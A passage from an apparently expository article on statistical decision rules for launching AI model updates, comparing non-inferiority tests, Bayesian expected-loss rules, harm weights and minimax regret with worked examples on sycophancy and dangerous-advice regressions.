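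Goldberg and Johndrow suggest that the stricter convention may have survived because teams modify and retest changes that fail. eBay tested 99% of features nine times or fewer, and dividing 0.45 by nine gives 0.05. But when Goldberg and Johndrow combined all the results for each feature, assuming that the modifications had no effect, the best threshold was again about 0.46. Retesting therefore justifies a strict threshold mainly when a team judges each result in isolation. The eBay result also depends on revenue gains offsetting losses, which is more plausible for money than for harm to users.

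A developer who sees the tolerance as a limit, not a break-even point, can count only the part of the regression beyond it. The loss is then max(d − 2, 0), which is 0 for a regression of 1 point and 3 for a regression of 5. If the posterior is normal with mean m and standard deviation v, the expected loss is

v × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))], where z = (2 − m) / v

and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. With the flat prior, z is 0.40 and the expected loss is 1.26 × (0.369 − 0.40 × 0.346) = 0.29 points. With the normal prior, it is 0.011 points. The normal prior thus lowers the excess probability by a factor of 10 but the expected loss by a factor of 27, because it also makes large overshoots less likely. If the regression does exceed the tolerance, the average overshoot is 0.84 points under the flat prior and 0.31 under the normal one.

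Two candidates can have the same excess probability but different expected losses. *Straightforward Bayesian A/B testing with Dirichlet posteriors* (2025) illustrates this with two test results that are equally likely to beat the control, where the one with the wider distribution has the larger expected loss. In the launch example, a smaller evaluation might give a posterior with a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 2.52. The excess probability would still be about 35%, but the expected loss would double to 0.58 points.

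A convex loss grows faster than the regression, so it gives extra weight to rare, large regressions. Squaring the overshoot, for example, makes a 6-point regression 16 times as bad as a 3-point one. The table compares the loss shapes for the candidate with 95 sycophantic responses, using the priors from the section on past updates.

| Prior | Posterior mean (linear loss) | Excess probability (fixed costs) | Expected overshoot | Expected squared overshoot |
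|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.5 | 35% | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Normal, τ = 1 | 0.58 | 3.5% | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| Fat-tailed mixture | 0.28 | 1.9% | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| Robust prior | 0.67 | 6.4% | 0.035 | 0.039 |

Compared with the normal prior, the fat-tailed mixture gives a lower posterior mean and a lower excess probability, but a slightly higher expected overshoot and more than twice the expected squared overshoot. A developer using fixed losses would therefore consider the candidate safer under the fat-tailed prior, while one using a convex loss would consider it more dangerous.

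The right shape for the loss function depends on how the harm arises. If each sycophantic response does a small, separate amount of damage, a linear loss is reasonable. A convex loss is better if a large regression also causes harms that a small one does not, such as the rollback and loss of public trust that followed the GPT-4o update in April 2025. Squared loss is only one convex loss, so a developer should check whether another would change the decision.

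### The threshold of caring

To turn an expected loss into a decision, the developer has to decide how much loss is acceptable. Stucchio's rule for A/B tests sets a limit in advance and continues the test until the expected loss from choosing one version falls below it. The blog post *bayesian ab decision rule* calls this limit the "threshold of caring", because the experimenter does not care which version wins if the difference is smaller than that. In Stucchio's example, a company testing button colors hopes for a 10% improvement and would not mind a 0.2% decline, so it sets the limit at 0.002.

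Stucchio's loss counts any worsening, however small. If the developer tolerates a regression of up to 2 points, it can instead use the expected overshoot, which is the expected amount by which the regression exceeds that tolerance. With a limit of 0.2 points on the expected overshoot, the example update qualifies for launch under the normal prior, where the overshoot is 0.011 points, but not under the flat prior, where it is 0.29 points.

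The limit applies to the loss averaged over all cases, including those where the choice is right and the loss is zero, although Stucchio describes it as the loss to expect if the choice is wrong. A limit of 0.2 points would therefore allow a 2% chance of overshooting the tolerance by 10 points. A developer who finds this unacceptable needs a convex loss or a separate limit on large regressions.

The limit is also only as reliable as the prior. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) reports 5,000 simulated tests that stopped as soon as the expected loss fell below the threshold. When the prior matched the process that generated the data, the average loss equaled the threshold. With a flat prior that did not match, it exceeded the threshold.

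In Schultzberg and Frånberg's simulations, the expected-loss rule launched about half of the changes that had no effect. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows and the expected loss of choosing whichever version is ahead falls toward zero, even if the lead is due to chance. They conclude that the rule minimizes losses only when launching a useless change has almost no downside.

The equivalent case for the launch decision is a candidate whose true regression equals the tolerance. The developer would launch about half of such candidates. This does no harm if the tolerance is a true break-even point, but is a poor result if the developer has promised to stay within it. Replacing a model also usually requires users to adjust and businesses to retest products they built on the old version. The developer should add this burden to the loss from launching.

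### Weighing several behaviors

An update usually changes several behaviors at once. A *harm weight* is the loss assigned to one percentage point of regression in a particular behavior. With a linear loss, the developer multiplies each posterior mean regression by its harm weight, counting improvements as negative regressions, then adds the results and launches the update if the total is negative.

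Suppose the candidate is slightly more sycophantic, hallucinates less and gives dangerous medical advice slightly more often:

| Behavior | Posterior mean regression | Harm weight | Weighted regression | With equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +0.6 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Hallucination | −1.0 | 2 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Dangerous medical advice | +0.05 | 60 | +3.0 | +0.05 |
| Total | | | +1.6 | −0.35 |

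The developer should hold the candidate back under these harm weights but launch it under equal weights. Any benefit outside the table, such as better coding, would count as negative loss and would need to be worth more than 1.6 points of sycophancy to reverse the decision to hold.

The trade is easier to judge in numbers of responses. In every 100,000 responses, the candidate would give 600 more sycophantic answers, 1,000 fewer hallucinated ones and 50 more pieces of dangerous advice. If the weights on sycophancy and hallucination stay fixed, the developer would hold the candidate back whenever the weight on dangerous advice is above 28. People who disagree about whether that weight should be 40 or 200 would therefore still make the same decision.

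A high weight also magnifies any error in the estimate for a rare behavior. In the earlier example of a dangerous behavior that the candidate never showed in 1,000 responses, flat priors give a posterior mean regression of about +0.09 points. At a weight of 60, this would add 5.3 to the total, enough to hold the candidate back.

Ng and Imbens use a linear loss of this kind for their Amazon experiments. Managers specify a trade-off vector listing amounts of each metric that they consider equally valuable. In their example, the vector (10, 1, −10,000) means that one unit of profit is worth 10 units of revenue or $10,000 of investment. Inverting these amounts gives the weights, so a metric with a small entry gets a large weight. For the three behaviors above, the vector would be (60, 30, 1), because 60 points of sycophancy are as bad as 30 points of hallucination or 1 point of dangerous advice.

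It is easy to reverse the weights by mistake, partly because an earlier formula in the paper uses the vector's entries directly as weights, while this one inverts them. A developer who entered the harm weights 1, 2 and 60 into the inverting formula would give dangerous advice one-sixtieth the weight of sycophancy.

The loss function also includes costs for launching and rolling back, but it counts the policy's effect twice, as a gain from launching and as a loss from rolling back. The rule therefore gives the costs only half the influence they should have. If a policy brings benefits worth 6 and costs 10 to launch and nothing to roll back, the loss is 4 for launching and 6 for rolling back, so the rule launches a policy that loses money. Ng and Imbens's examples avoid the problem because they assume equal costs for launching and rolling back. Counting the effect only as a gain from launching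 would correct the error.

Those examples show how to decide without agreeing on exact weights. Ng and Imbens plot the expected loss across a range of trade-offs. In one experiment, the policy worsened both metrics, so rolling it back was right under every reasonable trade-off. In another, launching was right if Amazon would invest at least 100 units for each unit of improvement in customer experience. Managers then only had to decide whether Amazon would invest that much, not the exact amount it would invest.

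### Where the weights come from

Ng and Imbens discuss three sources for the weights. The most direct is the judgment of the people responsible for the business, but they often disagree. A company can instead infer the weights from past decisions, by looking for weights that would have justified all of them. Sometimes no such weights exist, and when they do, they reproduce any past mistakes. OpenAI's launch of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, would suggest a very low weight on sycophancy. Finally, a company can predict the consequences of a change, such as the revenue from faster delivery, but it often cannot check the accuracy of these predictions. For AI behaviors, this would mean estimating how often each kind of response leads to real harm, which would be the best basis for the weights if developers had the data.

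Medical researchers have more experience with asking experts for their judgments. *A Bayesian non-inferiority approach using experts’ margin elicitation* describes a trial that compares a half dose of a steroid with the full dose in women at risk of giving birth prematurely. The researchers sent questionnaires to 78 doctors, and 44 replied. For each complication in newborns, the doctors gave the highest rate they would accept with the half dose and rated the complication's severity on a scale where death was 100.

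The researchers used the severity ratings to limit how often the trial could miss an unacceptable increase in a complication. The limit was 10% for death and rose by half a percentage point for each point a complication was rated below 100. The limit on false alarms was 10% for every complication. The researchers then used simulations to find cut-offs that met these limits. At the final analysis, they would report an unacceptable increase if the posterior probability of one reached the cut-off.

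| Complication | Median severity | Highest rate of missed increases | Final cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 100 | 10% | 63% |
| Severe brain hemorrhage | 88 | 16% | 60% |
| Necrotizing enterocolitis (a bowel disease) | 70 | 25% | 82% |
| Retinopathy (an eye disease) | 60 | 30% | 71% |

The cut-offs do not follow the order of severity because they also depend on how common each complication is and how large an increase the doctors would accept. For an AI developer, this is a reason not to use the same cut-off for every behavior.

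However, the cut-off for death is hard to defend as a judgment about harm, because it implies that a false alarm is 1.7 times as bad as missing an unacceptable increase in deaths. The simulations did not reveal this problem because the smallest increase classed as unacceptable was from 39% to 58%, which even a loose cut-off would nearly always catch. Limiting error rates in a few scenarios can therefore produce a rule that does not reflect how bad each mistake is.

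The questionnaire also shows two problems with elicitation. First, most of the doctors said they would accept no increase at all, which is not a usable margin for a non-inferiority test. An AI developer's staff would probably say the same about dangerous advice. Second, rating scales tend to compress differences. If the ratings were used as harm weights, five cases of retinopathy would be as bad as three deaths. The researchers did not use them that way, but a developer who asked staff to rate harms from 0 to 100 might be tempted to.

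It is better to ask about trade-offs directly. For example, the developer could ask how many extra sycophantic answers would be as bad as one extra piece of dangerous medical advice. If the answer is 60, the dangerous advice gets 60 times the weight of a sycophantic answer. Further questions can test whether this is consistent. Someone who says that one hallucination is as bad as two sycophantic answers, and that one piece of dangerous advice is as bad as 30 hallucinations, should also say that the dangerous advice is as bad as 60 sycophantic answers. The developer should put these questions to several people, including some outside the company, keep the full range of answers, and fix the weights before seeing the evaluation results.

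### Objections to trading harms

Some people would refuse to answer such questions because they believe that no number of better answers can make up for advice that gets someone killed. The usual reply is that the developer makes this trade anyway, since launching the candidate in the example implies a weight below 28 on dangerous advice, even if nobody has written it down. This is a good argument for making the weights explicit, but it does not show that enough benefit can offset any harm. A developer may have a duty not to expose people to certain risks, and an average cannot represent such a duty.

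A large enough benefit can also offset a harm at any finite weight. With a weight of 60, the increase in dangerous advice adds 3.0 to the total, and a reduction in hallucination of just over 1.8 points would offset both that and the rise in sycophancy. Ng and Imbens suggest protecting a metric by inflating its weight, but then that metric's estimate, including its sampling error, determines the decision. A linear loss also rewards improvements at the same rate as it penalizes regressions. If the weight on dangerous advice were 1,000, a reduction of 0.05 points would offset almost 50 more points of sycophancy.

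A hard limit is more reliable. The developer launches only if the weighted total is favorable and the excess probability for each severe harm is below its own cut-off. Assuming a roughly symmetric posterior, the candidate in the example has an excess probability of about 50% if the tolerance for dangerous advice is 0.05 points. It therefore fails no matter how much it reduces hallucination. The developer can then use moderate weights for the remaining trade-offs.

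Hard limits have drawbacks too. No evaluation can prove that the risk is zero, so the developer still has to choose a tolerance and a cut-off. A limit can also block an update that would reduce harm overall, such as one that gives dangerous medical advice slightly more often but helps with violence much less often. The developer should therefore reserve hard limits for a few severe harms and consider the incumbent model's other dangers when setting them.

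Adding up harms and benefits also ignores who receives them. Programmers may benefit most from fewer hallucinations, while people in a mental health crisis may suffer most from more sycophancy. Where possible, the developer can measure regressions separately for vulnerable groups and give each group its own weight or hard limit. This prevents benefits to many users from hiding serious harm to a few, but it does not give those few any say in the decision. The developer also profits from the launch, so it has a reason to set low harm weights. Publishing the weights and involving outsiders in choosing them would make it harder to set them too low unnoticed.

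### A rule without a prior

A developer who accepts the loss function but distrusts the prior can use *minimax regret*. A decision's regret is its extra loss compared with the best decision for the true regression. With a linear loss that breaks even at 2 points, launching a candidate whose true regression is 3 points has a regret of 1 point, and holding back one whose true regression is 0 has a regret of 2 points. For each possible true regression, the developer multiplies the regret of the wrong decision by the probability that a given decision rule would make it. The minimax-regret rule is the one that makes the largest of these products as small as possible.

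*Getting the Most Out of A/B Tests Using the Asymptotic Minimax-Regret Criteria* (Joo and Chiong, 2025) shows that when choosing between two marketing actions with a large sample, the minimax-regret rule is to pick the new one whenever its estimated effect is positive. For a model update, this means launching whenever the observed regression is below the tolerance, so the sycophancy example passes. With a standard error of 1.26 points, the rule's worst expected regret is 0.21 points, reached when the true regression is about 0.95 points above or below the tolerance. The non-inferiority test's worst expected regret is about 1.1 points, because it often holds back candidates well within the tolerance.

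This comparison treats a point of excessive regression as no worse than a point of forgone benefit. If harm counts for more, the minimax-regret rule becomes stricter. It matches the 5% non-inferiority test when a point of excessive regression is about 100 times as bad as a point of forgone benefit. The developer doesn't need a prior to use minimax regret, but must still choose how heavily to weight harm. The rule also makes no use of the record of past updates, even when that record is long and relevant.

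## Where Bayesian rules and non-inferiority tests disagree

The candidate with 95 sycophantic responses fails the non-inferiority test but passes a Bayesian rule that uses the normal prior from past updates. Expressing each rule as the largest observed regression it accepts makes it easier to find out how often the two disagree and which one leads to worse mistakes.

### The acceptance boundaries

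Let T be the tolerance, s the standard error and y the observed regression. The multiplier z is 1.645 for a 5% level. The non-inferiority test accepts a candidate when y + z × s is at most T, so its boundary is

y ≤ T − z × s.

The Bayesian rule launches when no more than 5% of the posterior lies above T. For a normal posterior, this means that the posterior mean plus z posterior standard deviations is at most T:

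The Bayesian rule accepts an update when B × y + (1 − B) × μ + z × √B × s ≤ T, where B = τ² / (τ² + s²). Here y is the measured regression, s is its standard error, μ and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the normal prior, T is the largest acceptable regression, and z is the standard normal quantile for the required posterior probability.

Solving for y gives the Bayesian boundary:

y ≤ [T − (1 − B) × μ − z × √B × s] / B.

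*On the Calibration of Bayesian Success Criteria and Operating Characteristics* (Yang, Wang and Yuan, 2026) derives the same boundary for clinical trials, where the signs are reversed because a larger effect is better.

In the example, T is 2, s is 1.263, μ is 0 and τ is 1:

- Bayesian rule: (2 − 1.645 × 0.784) / 0.385 = 1.84 points
- non-inferiority test: 2 − 1.645 × 1.263 = −0.08 points

The Bayesian rule launches a candidate that looks up to 1.84 points worse than the incumbent, while the test requires the candidate to look 0.08 points better. (These figures hold the standard error at its value for the original candidate. It is slightly smaller for a candidate with fewer sycophantic responses, which is why one that ties the incumbent at 80 just passes the test.)

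Rearranging the Bayesian boundary shows where the gap comes from:

y ≤ T + (s² / τ²) × (T − μ) − z × s × √(1 + s² / τ²).

Compared with the test, the formula has an extra term that raises the boundary when the prior mean is below the tolerance, here by 3.19 points. It also subtracts more for uncertainty, 3.35 points instead of 2.08. Overall, the boundary rises by 1.92 points. With a flat prior (infinite τ), both differences vanish and the two rules are the same.

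### Two ways of counting errors

A candidate with true regression d is launched with probability Φ((boundary − d) / s). The table applies this formula to both rules.

| True regression | Bayesian rule launches | Test launches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 93% | 48% |
| 1 point | 75% | 20% |
| 2 points | 45% | 5% |
| 3 points | 18% | 0.7% |
| 4 points | 4% | under 0.1% |

By this measure, the Bayesian rule looks too permissive. Its false-acceptance rate at the tolerance is 45%, nine times the test's, and it accepts almost one in five candidates with a true regression of 3 points.

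The rule looks much better if the prior is right. Suppose the developer makes 1,000 updates whose true regressions follow the prior, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. About 23 of those regressions exceed the tolerance.

| Outcome, per 1,000 updates | Bayesian rule | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Launched, within the tolerance | 866 | 480 |
| Launched, beyond the tolerance | 8 | 1 |
| Held back, within the tolerance | 111 | 497 |
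| Held back, beyond the tolerance | 15 | 22 |

The Bayesian rule launches 87% of the updates, and the non-inferiority test launches 48%. The regression exceeds the tolerance in about 0.9% of the updates launched by the Bayesian rule and about 0.1% of those launched by the test.

Both tables are correct. The first conditions on the true regression, so its 45% figure applies only to candidates whose true regression is exactly 2 points. The second conditions on launch and gives the share of launched candidates that are bad. That share is low because bad candidates are rare under the prior. Yang and colleagues compare this to medical screening, where the share of healthy people who test positive differs from the share of positive results that are wrong, and only the second depends on how common the disease is.

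Developers need the first table to judge how well a rule would stop a bad candidate, and the second to estimate how many of their launches will turn out badly. To use the second table, they have to trust the prior.

The 0.9% is also well below the 5% cut-off, because most launched candidates have an excess probability well under 5%. Yang and colleagues prove that if the prior is right, the share of bad launches cannot exceed the cut-off.

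Per 1,000 updates, the Bayesian rule launches about 386 more acceptable ones and about 7 more unacceptable ones than the non-inferiority test does. If each kind of mistake always does the same amount of harm, the test is better only when a bad launch is more than about 54 times as harmful as a needless hold. That may be true for dangerous medical advice, but it is hard to believe for a slight increase in flattery.

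The choice between these error rates can reverse the conclusion drawn from a real trial. The CULPRIT-SHOCK trial, which Yang and colleagues reanalyzed, studied patients whose heart attack had sent them into shock. Doctors opened either only the artery responsible or all the badly blocked ones at once. Within a year, 50.0% of the first group and 56.9% of the second had died or needed treatment for kidney failure, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. With flat priors, the probability that opening only one artery had no advantage was 3.5%, too high for a rule with a false-acceptance rate of 2.5%.

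Yang and colleagues then chose the cut-off so that only 2.5% of successful trials would be wrong, assuming that true effects followed a prior based on an earlier patient registry. This raised the cut-off to 22.8%, and the trial succeeded easily. The same rule would approve a treatment with no advantage 22% of the time.

The registry provides little support for such a change. It included only 37 patients who had the more extensive treatment, so the prior is very wide and puts more than a third of its probability on true differences larger than 10 percentage points. Treatments with almost no effect are rare under this prior, which keeps the share of wrong successes low. When Yang and colleagues assumed instead that the simpler treatment was probably worse and allowed only 1% of successes to be wrong, the trial failed.

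### How the gap changes with the amount of data

The rules differ less as the amount of data grows. The table uses the same prior and assumes that the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts.

| Prompts per version | Bayesian boundary | Test boundary | Bayesian launches at a true regression of 2 | Bayesian launches if the prior is right | Test launches if the prior is right |
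|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.03 | −2.65 | 76% | 91% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 1.84 | −0.08 | 45% | 87% | 48% |
| 4,000 | 1.57 | 0.96 | 25% | 91% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 1.61 | 1.34 | 17% | 93% | 89% |
| 100,000 | 1.82 | 1.79 | 8% | 96% | 96% |

With 10,000 prompts per version, the rules disagree about only 4% of updates, so the choice between them matters little to a developer who can run an evaluation of that size. The Bayesian rule's false-acceptance rate falls more slowly than the disagreement rate. It approaches 5% as the number of prompts grows, but is still 8% with 100,000 prompts.

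The first row is more worrying because, with 200 prompts, the Bayesian rule accepts an observed regression of 4 points, twice the tolerance. Before any testing, this prior puts the probability that the true regression exceeds the tolerance below 5%, and a small evaluation can raise it above 5% only if the result is very bad. A developer with a confident prior therefore has the same incentive to run small evaluations as one who relies on "no significant worsening".

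### Pessimistic priors and wrong ones

A pessimistic prior can make the Bayesian rule stricter than the non-inferiority test. With τ at 1 point and 1,000 prompts, this happens when the prior mean is above about 1.2 points. If past updates of the same kind had worsened sycophancy by 2 points on average, the Bayesian boundary would be −1.35, so the candidate would have to measure at least 1.35 points better than the incumbent. The rule would then launch only 0.4% of candidates with a true regression of exactly 2 points, compared with 5% for the test.

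The developer could also use the wrong prior. The next table shows what happens when true regressions average 0 or 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases.

| Rule | Launches, true average 0 | Of these, beyond the tolerance | Launches, true average 2 | Of these, beyond the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, prior mean 0 | 87% | 0.9% | 46% | 27% |
| Bayesian, prior mean 2 | 20% | 0.02% | 2% | 3% |
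| Non-inferiority test | 48% | 0.1% | 10% | 9% |

If a developer expects harmless updates but has switched to a training method that usually makes the model more sycophantic, 27% of its launches would exceed the tolerance. A smaller error in the prior is still a problem, because the share of bad launches passes 5% once the true average change is about 0.8 points. A developer with five past updates could easily make an error of that size.

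The non-inferiority test is more robust, but it is still affected. When half of all candidates exceed the tolerance, 9% of the launched candidates exceed it, even though the test's false-acceptance rate is still 5%. That rate limits only how often a bad candidate passes, so bad candidates can make up more than 5% of launches when good ones are scarce and rarely pass.

Yang and colleagues give a formula for the damage from a wrong prior. For a 5% cut-off, the share of launches that exceed the tolerance is at most

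1 / (19 × R + 1),

where R is the true odds that an update is within the tolerance divided by the odds that the prior implies. If the prior is right, R is 1 and the limit is 5%. If the true odds are half as good as the prior implies, the limit is 9.5%, and if they are a tenth as good, it is 34%. The formula assumes that the prior is wrong only about how common bad updates are, and still describes correctly how regressions vary among the good ones and among the bad ones.

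A developer can check for this problem by using one prior to make the decision and another to generate the simulated updates that test it. Best, Ajimi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the classical type I error*, recommend this for trials that borrow outside data. They call the second the design prior and use it to calculate measures such as the false-positive rate averaged over plausible true effects. The table above is a simple version of such a check. It shows how much the result depends on which column is closer to the truth, but not which column that is.

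### Failing to find harm

The non-inferiority test's low false-acceptance rate is easiest to appreciate next to a rule that lacks one. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, studied updates that must not get much worse on any *slice* of an evaluation, such as a language or a group of customers. They compared three rules:

- A point-estimate rule releases the candidate if the observed worsening on every slice is within the tolerance.
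- A no-detected-harm gate releases it unless the data show, at a stated significance level, that the worsening on some slice exceeds the tolerance.
- A non-inferiority gate releases it only if the data rule out an excessive worsening on every slice.

For a single slice and a flat prior, these rules correspond to launching when the excess probability is below 50%, 95% and 5%, respectively.

In the main simulation, the tolerance was a fall of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The candidate's true score fell by 0.022 on one slice and rose by 0.08 on all the others. Each slice had 512 examples, and Zhang and colleagues ran 20,000 trials for each number of slices. The table shows how often each rule released this harmful candidate.

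| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Exact non-inferiority test | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The no-detected-harm gate gets worse at detecting harm as the number of slices grows because it applies a Bonferroni correction. With 32 slices, it stops a release only if the evidence of harm on at least one slice is very strong.

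The non-inferiority gate can test each slice at the full 5% level. A harmful candidate is released only if it passes the test on the slice where it is too much worse, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other slices there are.

The 99.7% figure comes from a mild case, in which the candidate exceeded the tolerance by only a tenth. Zhang and colleagues also calculate a more serious case, in which the true fall is four times the tolerance and the standard error is twice the tolerance. The no-detected-harm gate still releases that candidate 56% of the time, compared with 0.08% for the non-inferiority test.

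This is a warning to users of Bhardwaj's AgentAssay and the AGO gate of Zeloni and colleagues. If a team under pressure launched every update that didn't get a "fail" from AgentAssay (above 95%) or a "block" from the AGO gate (80% or more), it would be using a no-detected-harm gate, or something close to it.

Zhang and colleagues did not test a Bayesian rule with an informative prior. By a rough calculation, a rule that pooled the 32 slices under a single normal distribution would release the harmful candidate about two-thirds of the time at a 5% cut-off, because of the gains on the other 31.

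The non-inferiority gate also rejects good candidates. When the candidate's true score rose by 0.01 on every slice, the gate released it 96% of the time with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32, because every slice had to pass. With 2,048 examples per slice, it released the candidate essentially every time.

Updates to real models fared worse. Zhang and colleagues trained small neural networks to recognize handwritten digits, treating each digit as a slice with a tolerance of 3 percentage points. In five runs, they continued training on only the digits 0 to 4, which cut average accuracy from 94.8% to 73.0%. In five others, they continued training on all ten digits, which raised average accuracy to 95.9%. They then blended the old and new networks and tested the most promising blend from each run. All ten blends failed, so the procedure kept the old network every time.

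The gate in this experiment had only about 36 test images per digit and used a very cautious bound that works for any scores between 0 and 1. To pass, a blend had to beat the incumbent by about 38 points on every digit, which is impossible when the incumbent is already more than 90% accurate. A sharper test would not have solved the problem, because a network that was truly 3 points worse could still match the incumbent on all 36 images of a digit a third of the time. With so few images, the developer can only collect more, rely on a prior or keep the old model.

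### What a non-inferiority verdict leaves open

A valid non-inferiority test can still accept a candidate that is worse than the incumbent. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, estimated how often a treatment that passes a non-inferiority trial is worse than the one it would replace. They collected 174 trials, of which 112 had a binary outcome such as cure or no cure. In those 112 trials, the median margin was 10 percentage points and the standard treatment's average success rate was about 82%.

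Gladstone and Vach simulated each trial 10,000 times with its own sample size and margin, drawing the new treatment's true effect from an assumed normal distribution. They kept the simulated trials that passed and counted how many of the treatments were truly worse. They used three different assumed distributions because nobody knows the real distribution of effects.

| Assumed share of new treatments that are worse | Average share among those that pass |
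|---|---|
| 50% | 36% |
| 69% | 52% |
| 84% | 68% |

In the middle scenario, the median chance that a treatment that passed was worse was 56% across all the trials. Among trials with death as the main outcome, the median was lower, at 41%, because their margins were tighter.

These figures are less alarming than they sound, because "worse" here means worse by any amount, including amounts well within the margin, which the trials were not designed to rule out. Gladstone and Vach also cite two reviews that found an average effect close to zero in non-inferiority trials, which makes the first row the most realistic. In the sycophancy example, if the prior is right, half of all updates make the model at least slightly worse, as do 28% of those launched under the test and 44% of those launched under the Bayesian rule.

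The study is better evidence about the choice of tolerance than about the choice of test. A wide tolerance lets through many small regressions whichever rule the developer uses. Gladstone and Vach propose limiting the margin so that, in the middle scenario, fewer than half of the treatments that pass are worse. This standard is still lenient, and calculating it requires an assumed distribution of true effects. A non-inferiority test does not use a prior, but judging whether its margin is strict enough may require one.

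### The case for each rule

The best argument for the non-inferiority test is that its guarantee doesn't depend on what the developer believes about past updates. A candidate whose true regression equals the tolerance passes about 5% of the time, even if the training method is new or the record of past updates is selective. An outsider can check the verdict without trusting the developer's prior.

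Lee (2023), in *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting*, considers what a drug regulator should do when a Bayesian analysis supports a new drug and a conventional analysis does not. Lee suggests calculating the Bayesian rule's conventional error rates at the planning stage, so that the two approaches can be compared on equal terms. Anyone proposing the rule in the example would then have to justify its false-acceptance rate of 45%.

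The guarantee holds only if the evaluation prompts are representative and the developer chooses the candidate before seeing the test results. In another of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a developer tested 100 slightly harmful candidates on the final evaluation and released any that passed at the 5% level. The developer released a harmful candidate 97.5% of the time. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. A Bayesian rule with a flat prior would fail in much the same way, but one whose prior correctly described the candidates would not need the correction.

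The best argument for the Bayesian rule is that it gives the developer the probability that this candidate's regression is too large, which is what the decision requires. Arjas and Gasbarra (2023), in *Is control of type I error rate needed*, argue that regulators should stop requiring Bayesian trials to meet a conventional false-positive limit, because this mixes two inconsistent methods and loses much of the benefit of the Bayesian one. They would instead limit the probability that a positive conclusion, once reached, is false. A rule that acts only when the posterior probability of error is below a set level meets this limit automatically if the prior is right.

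The Bayesian rule also rejects fewer good updates, but only because of its prior. According to *Practical approaches to Bayesian sample size determination in non-inferiority trials*, Bayesian planning usually requires more patients than the conventional calculation, unless the analysis uses an informative prior. The extra patients allow for uncertainty about the true effect, which the conventional calculation treats as known.

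The argument for the Bayesian rule is therefore only as strong as the evidence for the prior, and it is weakest when the person who chose the prior also wants to launch. Arjas and Gasbarra partly address this problem by using two priors in the same trial. The regulators approve the prior used to declare that a treatment works, and the company approves the prior used to give up on it. An AI developer could similarly let an outside reviewer set the prior used to approve a launch. If the reviewer expected updates of this kind to worsen sycophancy by 1.2 points on average, with the same spread, the Bayesian rule would be about as strict as the non-inferiority test.

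## Collecting more data and judging successive updates

A developer who is unsure about a candidate can also test it further before deciding. Most developers update their models repeatedly, so they need to know what the small regressions they accept add up to.

### What another 1,000 prompts are worth

New data can reduce the developer's expected loss only by changing the decision. The developer should collect more if the expected reduction exceeds the cost of the labels plus the loss from the delay. If no plausible result would change the decision, further testing is a waste, even though it would make the estimate more precise. *Save money on A/B testing by asking the right question* gives the example of a company that would adopt a new option only if it were 40% better. Suppose the data show that the new option is between 10% worse and 20% better. The company still doesn't know which option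 is better, but it can stop testing because the new one is clearly not 40% better.

In the sycophancy example, suppose a needless hold costs $100,000 and a bad launch costs $1.9 million, which gives a 5% cut-off. Under the normal prior, the excess probability is 3.5%. The expected loss is about $66,000 for launching and $97,000 for holding, so without more data the developer would launch.

Now suppose the developer can run another 1,000 prompts per version. The calculation has three steps:

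1. Work out the new posterior. Its standard deviation will be 0.67 points whatever the result, so the developer will launch if the new posterior mean is at most 2 − 1.645 × 0.67 = 0.90 points.
2. Predict the new posterior mean. With v for the current posterior standard deviation (0.78) and s for the standard error of the new batch (1.26), it follows a normal distribution centered on the current mean of 0.58, with standard deviation v² / √(v² + s²) = 0.41.
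3. Average the loss over the possible results. There is a 21% chance that the new mean will be above 0.90, which would require an observed regression of more than 1.75 points in the new batch. The developer would then hold the candidate back.

Testing lowers the probability of a bad launch from 3.5% to 1.2%, but adds a 19% probability of a needless hold. The expected loss falls from $66,000 to $41,000, so the data are worth about $25,000. If grading costs $5 per response and the delay costs $10,000, the total cost is $20,000 and the test is narrowly worth running. The table gives the same calculation for larger batches, assuming the same delay.

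| Extra prompts per version | Value of the data | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| 2,000 | $35,000 | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| 4,000 | $44,000 | $50,000 | −$6,000 |

With a flat prior, the developer would currently hold the candidate back, and testing another 1,000 prompts per version would be worth about $7,800, less than the labels alone would cost. The developer would launch the candidate only if it measured at least 0.4 points better than the incumbent in the new batch, which has a 14% chance of happening.

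The loss function matters as much as the prior. With a linear loss that breaks even at 2 points, the same batch would be worth 0.16 points of regression under the flat prior. Under the normal prior it would be worth almost nothing, because the decision would change only if the new batch showed a regression of 5.7 points or more.

### Looking at the results as they arrive

The developer could check the results after every 1,000 prompts and launch as soon as the candidate passes, instead of fixing the size of the new batch. With the ordinary non-inferiority test, five such checks raise the false-acceptance rate at the tolerance from 5% to about 13%.

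Deng and colleagues prove that a Bayesian posterior needs no such correction. In a very large set of candidates whose true regressions follow the prior, some will have produced exactly the same results so far, and the posterior gives the share of those that are unacceptable. A stopping rule that uses only the results so far must stop the test for all of these candidates or none of them, so stopping can't change the share. For example, a 4% excess probability is still 4% if the developer stopped because it had just dropped below 5%.

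Their simulations illustrate this with 100,000 tests of up to 100 observations each. Half the tests had no real effect, and the other half had an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. A test counted as finding an effect when the odds in favor of one reached 9 to 1, which should keep false findings to at most 10% of findings.

| | Single look at the end | Stop as soon as the odds reach 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
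| Tests without an effect that produced a claim | 1.8% | 6.0% |
| Tests with an effect that produced a claim | 46.5% | 59.9% |
| Share of claims that were false | 3.7% | 9% |

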